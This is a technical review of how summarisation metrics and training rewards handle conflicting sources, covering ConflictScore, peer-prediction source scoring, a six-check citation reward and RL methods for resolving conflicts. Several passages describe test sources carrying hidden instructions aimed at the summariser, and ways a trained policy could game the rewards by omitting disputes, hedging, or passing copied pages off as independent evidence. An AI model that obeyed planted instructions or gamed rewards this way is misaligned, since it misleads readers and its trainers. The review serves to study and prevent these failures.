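Two recent methods account for disagreement between sources. ConflictScore measures how many of a summary's claims some sources support and others contradict. Truthful Text Summarization scores sources by how well they agree with one another and drops the low-scoring ones before a model writes the summary. Neither works as a training reward yet, because ConflictScore gives a perfect score to a summary that omits the disputed fact, and Truthful Text Summarization can give high scores to sources that agree only because they copied one another.

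### How pooled sources hide a disagreement

Ordinary precision counts a claim as correct if at least one source supports it, so Summary 1 of the warehouse fire scores 1.00 with its toll of 12 and would also score 1.00 with the city's 15. A policy trained on this score gets no extra reward for reporting that the figures differ.

FActScore assumes that sources don't conflict, and Min and colleagues warned that it does not apply where texts often contradict each other. They examined 30 unsupported claims by PerplexityAI and found that only one came from an inconsistency within Wikipedia, about how many awards a film had earned its director. Sets of news reports are less consistent, but later tools, including *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, have kept the same assumption.

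VeriScore's stricter rule doesn't solve the problem. It rejects both death tolls, so the policy would learn to leave the deaths out. Under either rule, the evaluator reduces the evidence from several documents to a single yes or no, so the score doesn't show that the documents disagree.

### Counting conflicted claims

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, keep the evidence from each document separate. A language model splits the text into claims and labels every claim against every document as supported, contradicted or irrelevant. A claim is conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. For n claims, where d⁺ documents support a claim and d⁻ contradict it, the two scores are

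$$\text{CS-C} = \frac{\text{conflicted claims}}{n} \qquad \text{CS-R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{claims}} \frac{d^-}{d^+ + d^-}$$

CS-C is the share of claims in conflict, and CS-R is the average share of contradicting documents. Lower is better for both.

Summary 1 contains two claims. All three sources support the claim that the fire was on Tuesday. Sources A and B support the toll of 12, and C contradicts it. One of the two claims is conflicted, so CS-C is 0.50, and CS-R is (0 + 1/3) / 2, or 0.17.

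Neither score can replace precision. Summary 2 gives the same toll but adds three inventions, and its scores are better, at 0.13 and 0.04. No source mentions the paint, the night or the owner's escape abroad, so these claims aren't conflicted, and they increase the number of claims over which the one real conflict is averaged. (The formula for CS-R is undefined for a claim that no source mentions. The calculation here counts it as zero.)

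### Can a model find the conflicts?

To test the labelling step, Liu and colleagues assembled ConflictBench from five existing datasets. Each of its 2,293 items pairs a single claim with several documents, and 1,280 items contain a conflict. Some conflicts come from controversial questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. Others involve different people or places with the same name, or passages altered to give a false answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash, used as the labeller, found 90% of all conflicts (recall), and 98% of the conflicts it reported were real (precision).

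The precision figure overstates performance because most of the items without a conflict are easy. In four of the five datasets, each of these items has a claim, one document that supports it and two random documents about something else. Only 79 of the items without a conflict use real web pages on the same question. The table, calculated from the published accuracies, separates the two groups.

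| Labeller | Conflicts found | False alarms, with random documents | False alarms, same-topic web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90% | 1% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 90% | 3% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 3% | 29% |

News reports of one event are more like the web pages than the random documents, so a false-alarm rate of 14–29% is the better guide, though it may be somewhat too high. Liu and colleagues inspected 50 of Gemini's errors from across the whole benchmark and attributed 28 to wrong or outdated labels in the original datasets. In another 11, the document contradicted itself. For example, one article reported research suggesting that cats can read human emotions, then concluded that no evidence shows they can read thoughts or emotions.

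### What lowers the score

The labeller follows an unusual rule that a document supports a claim if it supports any part of it. This is meant to reward sentences that acknowledge both sides of a disagreement. If a summary states that coffee improves alertness but may disturb sleep, an article reporting either effect counts as support.

The result therefore depends on how the extractor divides the sentence. Suppose a summary reports the Tuesday fire and then deals with the toll in one of the following ways.

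| What the summary adds | Claims | CS-C | CS-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 people died | 2 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 15 people died | 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| News reports give 12 deaths and the city 15, as one claim | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The same sentence, split into two claims | 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Some people may have died | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing about deaths | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The sentence with both tolls gets a perfect score as one claim, because each source supports part of it. If it is split into two claims, it scores worse than Summary 1, which leaves out the disagreement. The score in that row depends on the labeller treating "news reports give 12 deaths" as contradicted by the city's figure. A more careful labeller might not do so, since the news reports did give that number.

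The last two rows show a more serious weakness. A vague hedge and saying nothing about the dispute both score as well as an accurate account of it. The scoring doesn't penalise hedging even where the sources agree, so a summary could also include the claim that the fire "may have" happened on Tuesday without losing points.

CS-R also favours whichever version more documents repeat. A summary that gives only the city's toll scores twice as badly as one that gives only the toll of 12, because B repeats A.

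Liu and colleagues compared strict and lenient versions of the labelling prompt on 100 items, and accuracy was almost the same, at 93% and 92%. But ConflictBench supplies ready-made claims, most of them simple statements, so the comparison doesn't test scoring on sentences that give both sides of a disagreement.

### Asking for balance

How claims are divided may also explain a puzzling result. Liu and colleagues had three models write three-paragraph reports on 100 controversial topics from documents that disagreed. One prompt only asked for a report, another added a brief request to hedge and acknowledge conflicts, and a third gave detailed rules, including attributing information to its source. The table shows CS-C.

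| | Plain prompt | Brief request | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

About half of the claims were conflicted under every prompt, and the detailed rules made Qwen's score worse. Models may ignore requests for balance. Liu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the detailed rules led models to write "A reports X; B reports Y", which the extractor then split into two one-sided claims. If so, the reports may have become more balanced while the score stayed the same. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations without human ratings of the reports.

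The labels are more clearly useful as feedback. In a second experiment, four models answered two-option questions from TruthfulQA with ten web pages to consult. Each model then received the conflicts that ConflictScore had found in its answer and answered again. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 points, and was 0.8 to 2.2 points higher than with a prompt that only warned about contradictions. On questions where ConflictScore had detected a conflict, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed five of its 171 right answers to wrong ones.

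Part of that gain may come from the second attempt, which the models with the warning didn't get. The feedback can also push a model towards the majority view. One model first answered correctly that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several pages described chewing as illegal. ConflictScore gives every document the same weight, whether it is a government statement or a conspiracy site.

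### Scoring the sources

If some sources are more reliable than others, a summariser could give them more weight, but it would have to identify them without knowing the truth. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025), a paper from Google Research and Harvard, adapts an idea from economics called peer prediction. Peer prediction rewards honest reports when nobody can check the answers, for example when students grade each other's essays. Each person's reward depends on how their report compares with other people's.

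Their method, Truthful Text Summarization, has four steps:

1. To judge one source, a model writes a draft summary from other sources only and splits it into claims.
2. A model determines each source's stance on each claim, which is to support it, contradict it or take no stance.
3. A formula scores the source by how its stances match those of the others.
4. Sources below a threshold drop out, and the model writes the final summary from the rest.

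Because the draft leaves out the source's own text, that text doesn't determine the claims on which the source is judged. For example, a page full of claims about its own product isn't judged more favourably for including them. To save computation, Jiang and colleagues randomly divide the sources into two groups and judge each group on claims from the other.

For source i, another source j and K claims, the score is

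$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[S(r_{ik}, r_{jk}) - S(r_{i\ell}, r_{jm})\right]$$

Here r is a stance, and S is 1 if both sources support or both contradict, and 0 otherwise. The first term compares the stances of sources i and j on the same claim k. The second compares i's stance on a random claim ℓ with j's stance on a different random claim m. A source's final score is its average over all the other sources.

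### Why agreement across claims matters

The second term removes agreement unrelated to what the claims state. Suppose two careful sources support claims 1 and 3 and contradict claims 2 and 4, while four other sources contradict every claim.

The careful sources agree on every claim, so their same-claim agreement is 1. One's stance on a claim matches the other's stance on a different claim in a third of cases, so their score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Any two of the four sources that contradict everything also agree on every claim, but they agree just as often across different claims, so their score is 1 − 1, or 0. A careful source paired with one of these four scores 0.5 − 0.5, which is also 0.

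In a majority vote, the four sources would outvote the two careful ones on claims 1 and 3. They would also look the most reliable, since they nearly always agree with the majority.

Jiang and colleagues show what the score measures on average. If the same values apply to every claim, the expected score is

$$E[w_{ij}] = 2\pi(1-\pi)\,\alpha_i\,\alpha_j\,\eta_i\,\eta_j$$

where π is the share of claims that are true and α is the share on which a source takes a stance. The informativeness of a source, η, is its chance of supporting a true claim minus its chance of supporting a false one. A source that contradicts everything has an η of 0. A source that is right 90% of the time has an η of 0.8, and deliberately reversing some of its stances would only lower that figure. This is the basis of their proof that honesty is a source's best strategy when it wants to appear in the summary.

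The formula also implies two problems for news, because the score falls when most claims are true and when each source covers only some of them. If half the claims are true and two sources each take a stance on all of them with 90% accuracy, the expected score is 0.32. If 95% of the claims are true, it falls to 0.06, which is the threshold in the main experiments. If each source also covers only half the claims, it falls to 0.015. Good reports that mostly agree and contain different details could therefore all miss the threshold.

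The guarantees also need many claims. If an honest source's expected score is 0.05 above the threshold, the paper's formula requires more than 5,000 claims to keep the source's chance of being dropped below 5%. This is a worst-case bound, and the method can work with far fewer claims, but a summary of a fire may contain only a dozen.

### Results with invented and real sources

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 1,100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of Google searches, and 1,299 from ClashEval, which covers topics such as news and drugs. A model wrote seven sources for each question. Four accurately paraphrased a reference passage, and a fifth was correct but very short. A deceptive source argued for a wrong answer, and an adversarial one also contained hidden instructions aimed at the summariser.

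| | Natural Questions: correct answers | Precision | Recall | ClashEval: correct answers | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 25.1% | 40.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% | 49.3% | 22.0% |
| Prompt to keep majority claims | 27.5% | 43.4% | 26.5% | 30.2% | 58.7% | 25.4% |
| Filter for majority claims | 38.6% | 50.1% | 24.7% | 38.4% | 63.6% | 20.4% |
| Truthful Text Summarization | 72.3% | 76.1% | 37.2% | 77.1% | 86.2% | 31.5% |

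The gains are large, but the comparison with majority voting is uneven. Truthful Text Summarization removes bad sources before writing, whereas the majority filter starts from a plain summary of all seven sources, and the hidden instructions have often already corrupted that summary. The filter can delete false claims from it but can't add a correct answer that is missing.

In a separate, fairer comparison of the scoring rules, Jiang and colleagues added four sources that contradicted every claim and scored all the sources either by peer prediction or by how often they sided with the majority. The majority rule gave the four added sources its highest scores, and only 9.5% of the resulting answers were correct. Peer prediction gave them scores close to zero, and 74.2% of the answers were correct. The peer prediction result depended on lowering the threshold for a source's score from 0.06 to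 0.01, since the truthful sources averaged only about 0.03 and would have failed the original threshold.

In the main experiments, the short, correct source averaged 0.039 on Natural Questions and 0.053 on ClashEval, both below the threshold, while the full paraphrases averaged about 0.10. An official statement such as Source C is often short, so the method may drop the kind of source that an editor would trust.

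There is less evidence from real web pages. Jiang and colleagues found only 43 suitable questions, and added hidden instructions to one inaccurate page for each. Correct answers rose from 46.3% to 65.9%. The page with hidden instructions scored 0.021, but the deceptive source without them scored 0.047, close to the lowest-scoring truthful source at 0.049. Most of the improvement probably came from removing the page with hidden instructions. This test gives little reason to trust the scores for ordinary news sources that are simply wrong.

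### When one source copies another

The proof assumes that sources are independent once the truth is known. If the toll of 12 is wrong, source A's error must not make source B more likely to report 12. The fire example breaks this assumption because B repeats A's figure.

For simplicity, the example uses the six key facts, rather than claims from the other sources, to judge each source. A and B support the fire and the toll of 12 and contradict the toll of 15. C supports the fire and the toll of 15 and contradicts the toll of 12. Each source also supports the one detail that only it reports.

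| | Score with A | Score with B | Score with C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | – | 0.27 | −0.13 | 0.07 |
| Source B | 0.27 | – | −0.13 | 0.07 |
| Source C | −0.13 | −0.13 | – | −0.13 |

At a threshold of 0.06, A and B stay and C drops out. The final summary gives 12 deaths and omits both the city's figure and the investigation. If B's stances on the two tolls are removed because they aren't its own, A and C tie at −0.07, so A ranked above C only because of the copied figure. No source then passes the threshold.

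Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that near-duplicates break the assumption and recommend removing them first. That would catch a reprinted agency story but probably not B, which has its own text and a detail that A lacks. They also suggest giving trusted outlets more weight, so that one reputable source can outweigh many others. In this example, this weighting could push A and B below the threshold but could not bring C above it, because the weights apply to the sources C is compared with, and C has a negative score with both.

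The experiments don't test this problem. The accurate sources all paraphrased the same passage, which happened to be right, and they would have agreed just as much if it had been wrong.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) study a similar weakness among people in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Students could grade an essay by glancing at its length and grammar instead of reading it, and if they all did so, their grades would agree without effort. The paper proves that no general method based only on what graders report can guarantee that careful, honest grading is the most rewarding outcome for everyone. Similarly, a reporter can repeat the toll from an earlier news story, which is easier than calling the city.

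Their remedy is to have a trusted grader, such as a teaching assistant, check some of the essays. Students are then rewarded for agreeing with the trusted grade on the essays that were checked, and receive a fixed reward for the rest. This needs fewer checks than combining trusted grades with peer prediction. A trainer could likewise have people investigate a sample of the conflicts between sources, although they may not be able to find the answer for breaking news.

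Uncertainty also makes honest reporting harder to reward. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds that methods that reward honesty when people simply believe "yes" or "no" generally fail when beliefs come in degrees. Someone close to the dividing line may gain by misreporting. This applies to a reporter who is 55% sure of a toll, whose doubt isn't recorded by a stance of "supports".

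### Using the scores in a reward

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) used peer prediction as the reward to train an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made less truthful, and recovered most of the lost truthfulness. That reward scored the model's own answers, whereas Truthful Text Summarization scores the sources. All summaries in a GRPO group have the same sources, so the source scores alone can't rank the summaries.

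A trainer could weight each claim by its source's score, so that claims from reliable sources earned more reward. In the fire example, this would reward the toll of 12 and give the city's toll nothing. The trainer would therefore need to check where each source got its information before counting agreement. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) has a model judge whether several passages give independent support or are "dependent paraphrases of one narrative". This is the right thing to check, though a model can miss copying when the texts don't mention it.

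ConflictScore rates the summary itself, so a trainer could subtract it from F1, with a weight λ:

$$R = F_1 - \lambda \times \text{CS-C}$$

Suppose one summary states all six key facts and attributes each toll to its source, but each toll is extracted as a separate claim. A second summary leaves out the toll of 15, and a third leaves out both tolls.

| | F1, both tolls on the list | F1, only the toll of 12 on the list | CS-C |
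|---|---|---|---|
| Both tolls | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Only the toll of 12 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| No toll | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0 |

If both tolls are on the list of key facts, recall gives the honest summary the higher score at low λ, but leaving out the deaths scores higher once λ exceeds 0.6. If only the toll of 12 is on the list, leaving out the city's figure scores higher than reporting it at any λ above zero.

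The problem disappears if the list treats the disagreement as a single key fact, "the city puts the toll at 15 and news reports put it at 12", and the extractor keeps the sentence whole. The complete summary then has an F1 of 1.00 and a CS-C of 0, while each of the others has an F1 of 0.89, so the complete summary scores higher whatever the value of λ. Current extractors tend to split such sentences. Truthful Text Summarization, for example, prompts the model to remove any mention of sources and turn each perspective into its own claim.

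Recall would then penalise silence about the toll, but the reward would still need a penalty for false alarms, because a policy could otherwise hedge every sentence with no loss in CS-C. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026), a test of question answering from medical abstracts, is stricter. It requires an answer to commit to one conclusion, rather than list possibilities without ranking them, and to address the important evidence on the other side. That suits a medical question on which the evidence favours one answer. The sources don't settle the death toll, so the conclusion there should be that the figures differ. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) instead has a judge decide whether the sources conflict and, if they do, whether the answer acknowledges it.

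The attributions need checking too, since a policy could earn credit by citing extra sources for everything. *Attributable by Construction* (2026), which develops a summariser with citations, measures how well this works by adding the next most similar document to every citation, whether or not it supports the claim. A reward for attribution would have to keep this from raising the score, for example by deducting credit when a summary cites the city for the toll of 12.

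## What happens when models are trained on conflicting sources?

Models trained on conflicting sources cite more pages and choose the right answer more often, but nobody has yet shown that such training teaches a summariser to report a disagreement. Nearly all the evidence comes from question answering. Some rewards in that work are for describing the sources well and others are for giving a single right answer, and these two goals can conflict.

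### Six checks on an answer

Researchers at Tencent and Peking University designed the most detailed reward for the use of several sources, in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*. A language model acts as judge. It reads a question, the pages that a search found and an answer with citations, then runs up to six checks on the answer's core claim:

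1. The claim cites a page that exists and deals with the same subject. The page doesn't have to prove the claim.
2. At least two of the cited pages support the claim.
3. The support comes from at least two independent evidence roots. An evidence root is the original report, measurement or dataset from which one or more pages take the claim.
4. If the retrieved pages contradict each other about the claim, the answer acknowledges it. A difference in the level of detail is not a contradiction.
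5. If there is a conflict, the answer names at least two sources and gives the position of each. "Some sources say yes, others say no" fails. If the pages agree, the answer keeps their qualifications, so a drug approved for early-stage patients doesn't become a drug for all patients.
6. If there is a conflict, the answer either prefers one source for a good reason, such as its authority or date, or explains that the evidence can't settle the matter and what is missing.

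The judge stops at the first failure, and the number of the failed check becomes the label y. An answer that passes every check gets 7. The reward is

$$R = \frac{y-1}{6}$$

An answer without a valid citation therefore scores 0, one that ignores a conflict scores 0.50, and one that attributes both positions scores at least 0.83. Unlike ConflictScore, this reward does not favour summaries that omit a dispute.

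The reward's fourth check has no verdict for an answer that reports a conflict where none exists. The fifth can penalise needless doubt, but only if the judge has correctly decided that the pages agree. The second and third checks also penalise honest answers when there is little evidence. If the only evidence is one official statement, an answer that cites it gets a reward of at most 0.17. If ten websites have copied the statement, citing two of the copies raises the reward to 0.33 without adding any evidence.

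### Many pages, one root

The researchers use "false corroboration" to describe several cited pages taking a claim from the same original source. For example, Source B repeats Source A's death toll for the warehouse fire. To detect this, the judge looks for near-identical wording, the same unusual figures or quotations, and phrases such as "according to AP". Two reporters who each interview witnesses to the same event count as independent sources, but a page that only summarises other outlets' reports does not. Counting different websites would not have worked, because almost every answer passed that test.

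The Tencent researchers applied the checks to 256 answers from Yuanbao, the company's search assistant. Yuanbao's own checker had accepted all of them as correct.

| Result | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No valid citation | 23 | 9.0% |
| Only one supporting source | 4 | 1.6% |
| Several pages, one evidence root | 85 | 33.2% |
| Conflict ignored | 32 | 12.5% |
| Conflict poorly attributed | 16 | 6.3% |
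| Agreement overstated or understated | 9 | 3.5% |
| Sources poorly weighed | 2 | 0.8% |
| Passed every check | 85 | 33.2% |

A third of the answers looked well supported but relied on a single original source. Of the 54 answers that reached the fourth check with contradictory pages, 32 ignored the contradiction and only five passed every check. The data come from one service and are mainly in Chinese, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

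### A small model as judge

Real answers seldom reach the last checks, so they provide few examples for training a judge. The researchers therefore created their own examples from real questions and pages. They added documents where a case needed them, such as a contradicting source, and rewrote the answer to fail at a chosen check.

At first, a simple rule based on date format, text length and leftover web code identified 90.5% of the added documents with no false alarms. A judge trained on this material could have learned to spot the added documents instead of conflicts. The researchers then matched the documents' formatting to the surrounding pages, inserted them at random positions and added the same number to every set, after which the rule found none of them.

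Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, was trained on worked verdicts from a larger model and then with GRPO. It gave exactly the right label for 83.9% of the 1,160 constructed examples in a benchmark, up from 38.3% before training. Frontier models had checked these examples and human experts had selected them. The best model without this training, GLM-5.3-Flash, reached 86.6%, but it has 80 times as many parameters and wrote over six times as much text per verdict. Training on constructed examples also worked better than training on the same number of natural ones, by 12.6 points for Qwen3-4B.

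At 83.9% accuracy, about one label in six is wrong. The small judge was weakest at deciding whether an answer overstated or understated what its sources agreed on, which is the check closest to ordinary fact-checking.

### What the training changed

The Tencent researchers then used this judge to train Qwen3-8B, a model twice the judge's size, for 200 steps. They fixed the retrieved pages in advance, so the model could improve only by writing better answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded Qwen3-8B's answers to 512 questions before and after training.

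| Label | Where the answer failed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No valid citation | 186 | 20 |
| 2 | Only one supporting source | 42 | 4 |
| 3 | One evidence root | 123 | 172 |
| 4 | Conflict ignored | 63 | 110 |
| 5 | Attribution or scope | 53 | 123 |
| 6 | Weighing of sources | 20 | 33 |
| 7 | Passed every check | 25 | 50 |
| | **Mean label** | **2.83** | **4.19** |

The number of fully successful answers doubled, but most of the gain in the mean came from citations. Before training, 228 answers failed one of the first two checks, and 24 did afterwards. If the answers that passed both checks had kept their old mix of labels from 3 to 7, the mean would still have risen to 4.02, and that increase is 87% of the total gain.

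The model showed little sign of getting better at handling conflicts. Before training, 25 of the 161 answers that reached the fourth check passed every check, compared with 50 of 316 afterwards, or about 16% both times. The model could still have improved somewhat, because the additional answers that reached the fourth check after training may have dealt with harder questions.

Part of the early gain may be little more than formatting. In a separate trial, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model included a citation marker in only 12 of 256 answers, although its reasoning referred to documents by number in 133 cases.

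The reward also doesn't measure factual correctness or recall. The judge has no reference answer and checks only core claims, so a false side remark or a missing fact may not lower the reward. The researchers claim only that the model used its evidence better, not that its answers became more accurate, and they recommend pairing the reward with a check of the answer itself.

They also describe a test that would separate real gains from inflated ones. If all the support in a set of pages comes from one root, no truthful answer can get a label above 3, a limit they call the honest ceiling. An answer above it means either that the judge made a mistake or that the policy has learned to present copies as independent sources. The share of answers with a label of 4 or more rose from 31% to 62%, but the researchers do not report how many of these were above their ceiling. Using Gemini as the final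 judge gives some protection, since the policy had trained against a different model, but both judges followed the same instructions and might make the same mistakes.

### The warehouse summaries

We can try the checks on the three summaries of the warehouse fire if each summary cites its sources. Suppose the death toll is the core claim, each summary cites A and B for the toll of 12, and Summary 3 also cites C for the toll of 15.

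Summary 1 passes the first two checks and fails the third, because B took its figure from A. Summary 2 gets the same label despite its invented details about the paint, the night and the owner's escape, which aren't part of the core claim.

The result for Summary 3 depends on how the judge reads the third check. If each toll needs two roots, Summary 3 fails too, because the toll of 12 goes back only to A and the toll of 15 only to the city. If the judge considers all the sources cited for the death toll together, there are two roots and Summary 3 passes. It then also passes the fourth and fifth checks by attributing both figures, but fails the sixth because it gives neither a preferred figure nor a reason why none can be chosen.

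| | Two roots for each toll | Two roots overall | Factual F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Summary 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Summary 3 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

On the strict reading, all three get the same reward, so the policy would learn nothing from a GRPO group made up of them. The strict reading also better matches how the researchers built their examples of conflict, in which independent sources support the core claim and another source contradicts it. Conflicts in news are often between one report and another, and these cases never reach the conflict check. A trainer could solve this by checking for conflict before checking for independence.

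On the lenient reading, Summary 3 could keep the false claim that the owner went to jail and still earn the full reward by adding that the sources don't explain the difference.

The choice of core claim matters just as much. If the judge picks the fact that a fire happened on Tuesday, and Summary 1 cites A and C for it, there are two roots and no conflict. Summary 1 then earns 1.00 without mentioning the city's toll. The checks were designed for questions with one central answer, but a news summary has no obvious central claim.

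### Rewards for one right answer

Other researchers have trained models to settle conflicts between sources instead of describing them. In *KCR*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave a model a question and two long passages that supported different answers, only one of which was correct. Their method adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct answer.

For the logic reward, each passage is first turned into chains of names and relations. A program measures how much the meaning shifts from one chain to the next and adds up the shifts to give a logic score. It does the same for the sentences of the model's reasoning, and the model gets the reward if its score is closer to the correct passage's score than to the wrong one's. If the correct passage scores 2.0 and the wrong one 3.0, reasoning that scores 2.4 gets the reward. The score measures how abruptly a text moves between statements,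 not whether its argument is valid, so bad reasoning could also get the reward.

The consistency reward is meant to stop the model from blending contradictory material. It requires the model's reasoning and final answer to resemble the same passage, even if that passage is wrong. In the warehouse fire example, the answer "12 or 15" gets no reward because it resembles "12" and "15" equally.

*ReCon* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler reward, which is 1 if the answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. The paper is concerned with an imbalance between two kinds of conflict, those where the documents contradict each other and those where they contradict what the model learned in training. When a trainer mixes the two, the kind that produces larger advantages in GRPO dominates the updates.

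The size of the advantages depends on how often the model succeeds. With five attempts at a question, the mean absolute advantage is 0.98 if two attempts are right, 0.80 if one is right and 0 if none are. Kinds of conflict that the model usually gets wrong therefore have little influence on training.

ReCon compares the average for the two kinds at every step. If they differ by more than a small threshold, it returns to recent questions of the weaker kind on which every attempt failed. It picks a failed attempt that came close to the right answer, finds a point where the model suddenly became less certain, and samples new continuations from there. In the main experiment, this resampling happened at about 90% of steps and made training 18% longer.

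The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. F1 here measures word overlap between a short answer and the correct one, unlike the factual F1 used for summaries. RAMDocs is a second test collection that was not used in training.

| Training | Conflicts among documents | Conflicts with memory | Both | RAMDocs, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 78.4 | 74.2 | 76.6 | 53.3 |
| KCR | 82.2 | 74.6 | 79.3 | 52.3 |
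| ReCon | 82.0 | 83.0 | 82.8 | 58.7 |

ReCon's overall gain of 6.2 points over plain GRPO held up when every method had the same maximum number of attempts, and its lead over KCR held up across three repeated runs. Simply drawing more fresh attempts for the kind of conflict the model handled less well raised the score by less than a point. Training on one kind of conflict and then the other also failed, because the model lost much of what it had learned from the first.

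The column for conflicts among documents is more relevant to summarisation. There, ReCon gained 3.6 points and KCR did just as well. Some of the training on conflicts between documents and the model's memory could harm a summariser. When a model already knew the right answer, Ma and colleagues gave it only false documents and rewarded it for answering from memory. A summariser that learned to do this would state facts that none of its sources support.

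The scores also can't show how the models choose. When documents conflicted with each other, one supported the right answer and one to three supported others, so the models can't have been following the majority. They may have learned to weigh evidence or to recognise how the false documents were written.

### Does choosing one answer hide the disagreement?

When sources conflict, a reward for one right answer discourages the model from reporting both figures. Suppose the correct toll is 15 and a group contains four answers. Two give 15, one gives 12, and one attributes 12 to the news reports and 15 to the city. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the answer that accurately reports the disagreement gets the same penalty as the one that gives the wrong toll.

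This holds even when the policy is uncertain. If it assigns 15 a 60% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.6 for guessing 15 and 0 for giving both figures. Guessing is still the better strategy at 51%.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a puzzle game. A key usually opens a chest, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer will work. Before reinforcement learning, small models' probability of choosing the hammer was about the same as the chance that the lock had changed. After one failure with the key, that chance was 21%, and the models chose the hammer with 22% probability. After two failures, the figures were 57% and 56%. After reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer with 10% probability after one failure and 77% after two. They made better choices and won more games,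 but their behaviour no longer reflected how uncertain the situation was.

In that game, uncertainty appeared as a mix of choices over many attempts rather than as a sentence that gave both possibilities. The experiment therefore supports the general point about rewards but does not show what would happen to summaries.

The damage might be limited, for two reasons. A model may learn to give one answer to a question but still present both sides in a summary. It also has to compare two documents to choose between them, and that skill could help it notice contradictions.

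Rewarding a single answer also makes sense when the sources contain enough information to settle the question. In cases like the warehouse fire they don't, so the reward would depend on a correct answer that nobody could work out from them. If such cases made up much of a summariser's training, it would probably learn to present guesses as facts. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues tested whether their models became less likely to report disagreements, so the size of the effect is unknown.

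### Behaviour that is too rare to reward

Even a reward that favours reporting disagreements can fail if the model hardly ever reports one. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues first trained their models on games that contained few examples of the correct use of the hammer. Reinforcement learning then either taught a model to switch from the key to the hammer for every kind of obstacle or taught it nothing. Where the switch was rarest to begin with, reinforcement learning made it rarer still, because the model kept earning rewards with the key.

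The number of groups in which at least one attempt used the new tool and won predicted which runs would succeed. A run had a 10% chance of success with about 10 such groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with about 80. A second winning attempt in the same group added little, so for a fixed number of attempts, many small groups worked better than a few large ones.

If a model properly reports a conflict in a share p of its summaries, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one such summary is

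$$1-(1-p)^8$$

At p = 5%, a trainer would need about 100 groups to expect 35 successful ones. At 1% it would take about 450, and at 0.1% about 4,400. These figures are only illustrations, because the threshold of 35 comes from tiny models in a game and changed with the training settings. A reward with intermediate steps, such as the one based on the six checks, should also make learning easier, since it can give a policy some credit for mentioning a conflict before the policy learns to attribute it.

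Another remedy is to show the model the right behaviour before rewarding it. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, first posted December 2025, revised 2026) used supervised fine-tuning alone, on 862 examples. The models first write a trace in which they label each document as supporting, partly supporting or irrelevant, then classify the conflict as one of the five types from Cattan and colleagues. They then write an answer with citations, or refuse if the evidence is insufficient.

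The training mainly taught the models when to refuse. On a test of 736 questions, four models had an F1 for refusals of at most 0.429 without the training. With it, they reached at least 0.826, whichever of three prompts they received. Models trained on the same examples without the traces did worse.

The effect on disagreements was much smaller. The share of answers that followed the right policy for their type of conflict rose from 0.74 to 0.79 on average across the eight published comparisons, but for one model with a detailed prompt it fell from 0.81 to 0.78. Giving the trained models the correct conflict type raised this score by only 0.013, so misclassification was not the main obstacle. The score is uncertain because the automatic judges agreed only moderately with people about it.

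Mishra and colleagues next plan to use preference training that rewards traces for matching the human-checked labels, including the type of conflict. A model would then be rewarded for recognising a disagreement without having to choose between the sources, but this would not ensure that the final text mentions the disagreement.

### Summarisers themselves

No published study appears to have trained a multi-document summariser with a reward for how it handles conflicts. In the closest work on summaries, Yang and colleagues adjust a model's activations during generation, and Aghaebe and colleagues combine the sources' views before generation. Li and colleagues train a summariser by reinforcement learning, but their topic reward gives the same score to summaries that differ only in the death toll they report.

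Adapting the six checks from answers to summaries would take more than replacing the question with a headline. A summary contains many facts, and if the judge applied the checks to each one, any fact reported by only one source could score no higher than 0.17. The policy would then learn to leave out the evacuation, even though including it would increase a recall reward. A trainer could avoid this by requiring several sources only for disputed facts, and could add factual F1 to penalise invented ones.

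Grading would also take more calls to the judge. The Tencent researchers used roughly 300,000 calls to grade about 100,000 answers during training, or about three per answer, because the judge stops at the first failure. At that rate, a summary with six facts, each judged separately, would need about 18 calls, and a training run of the same length would need about 1.8 million.
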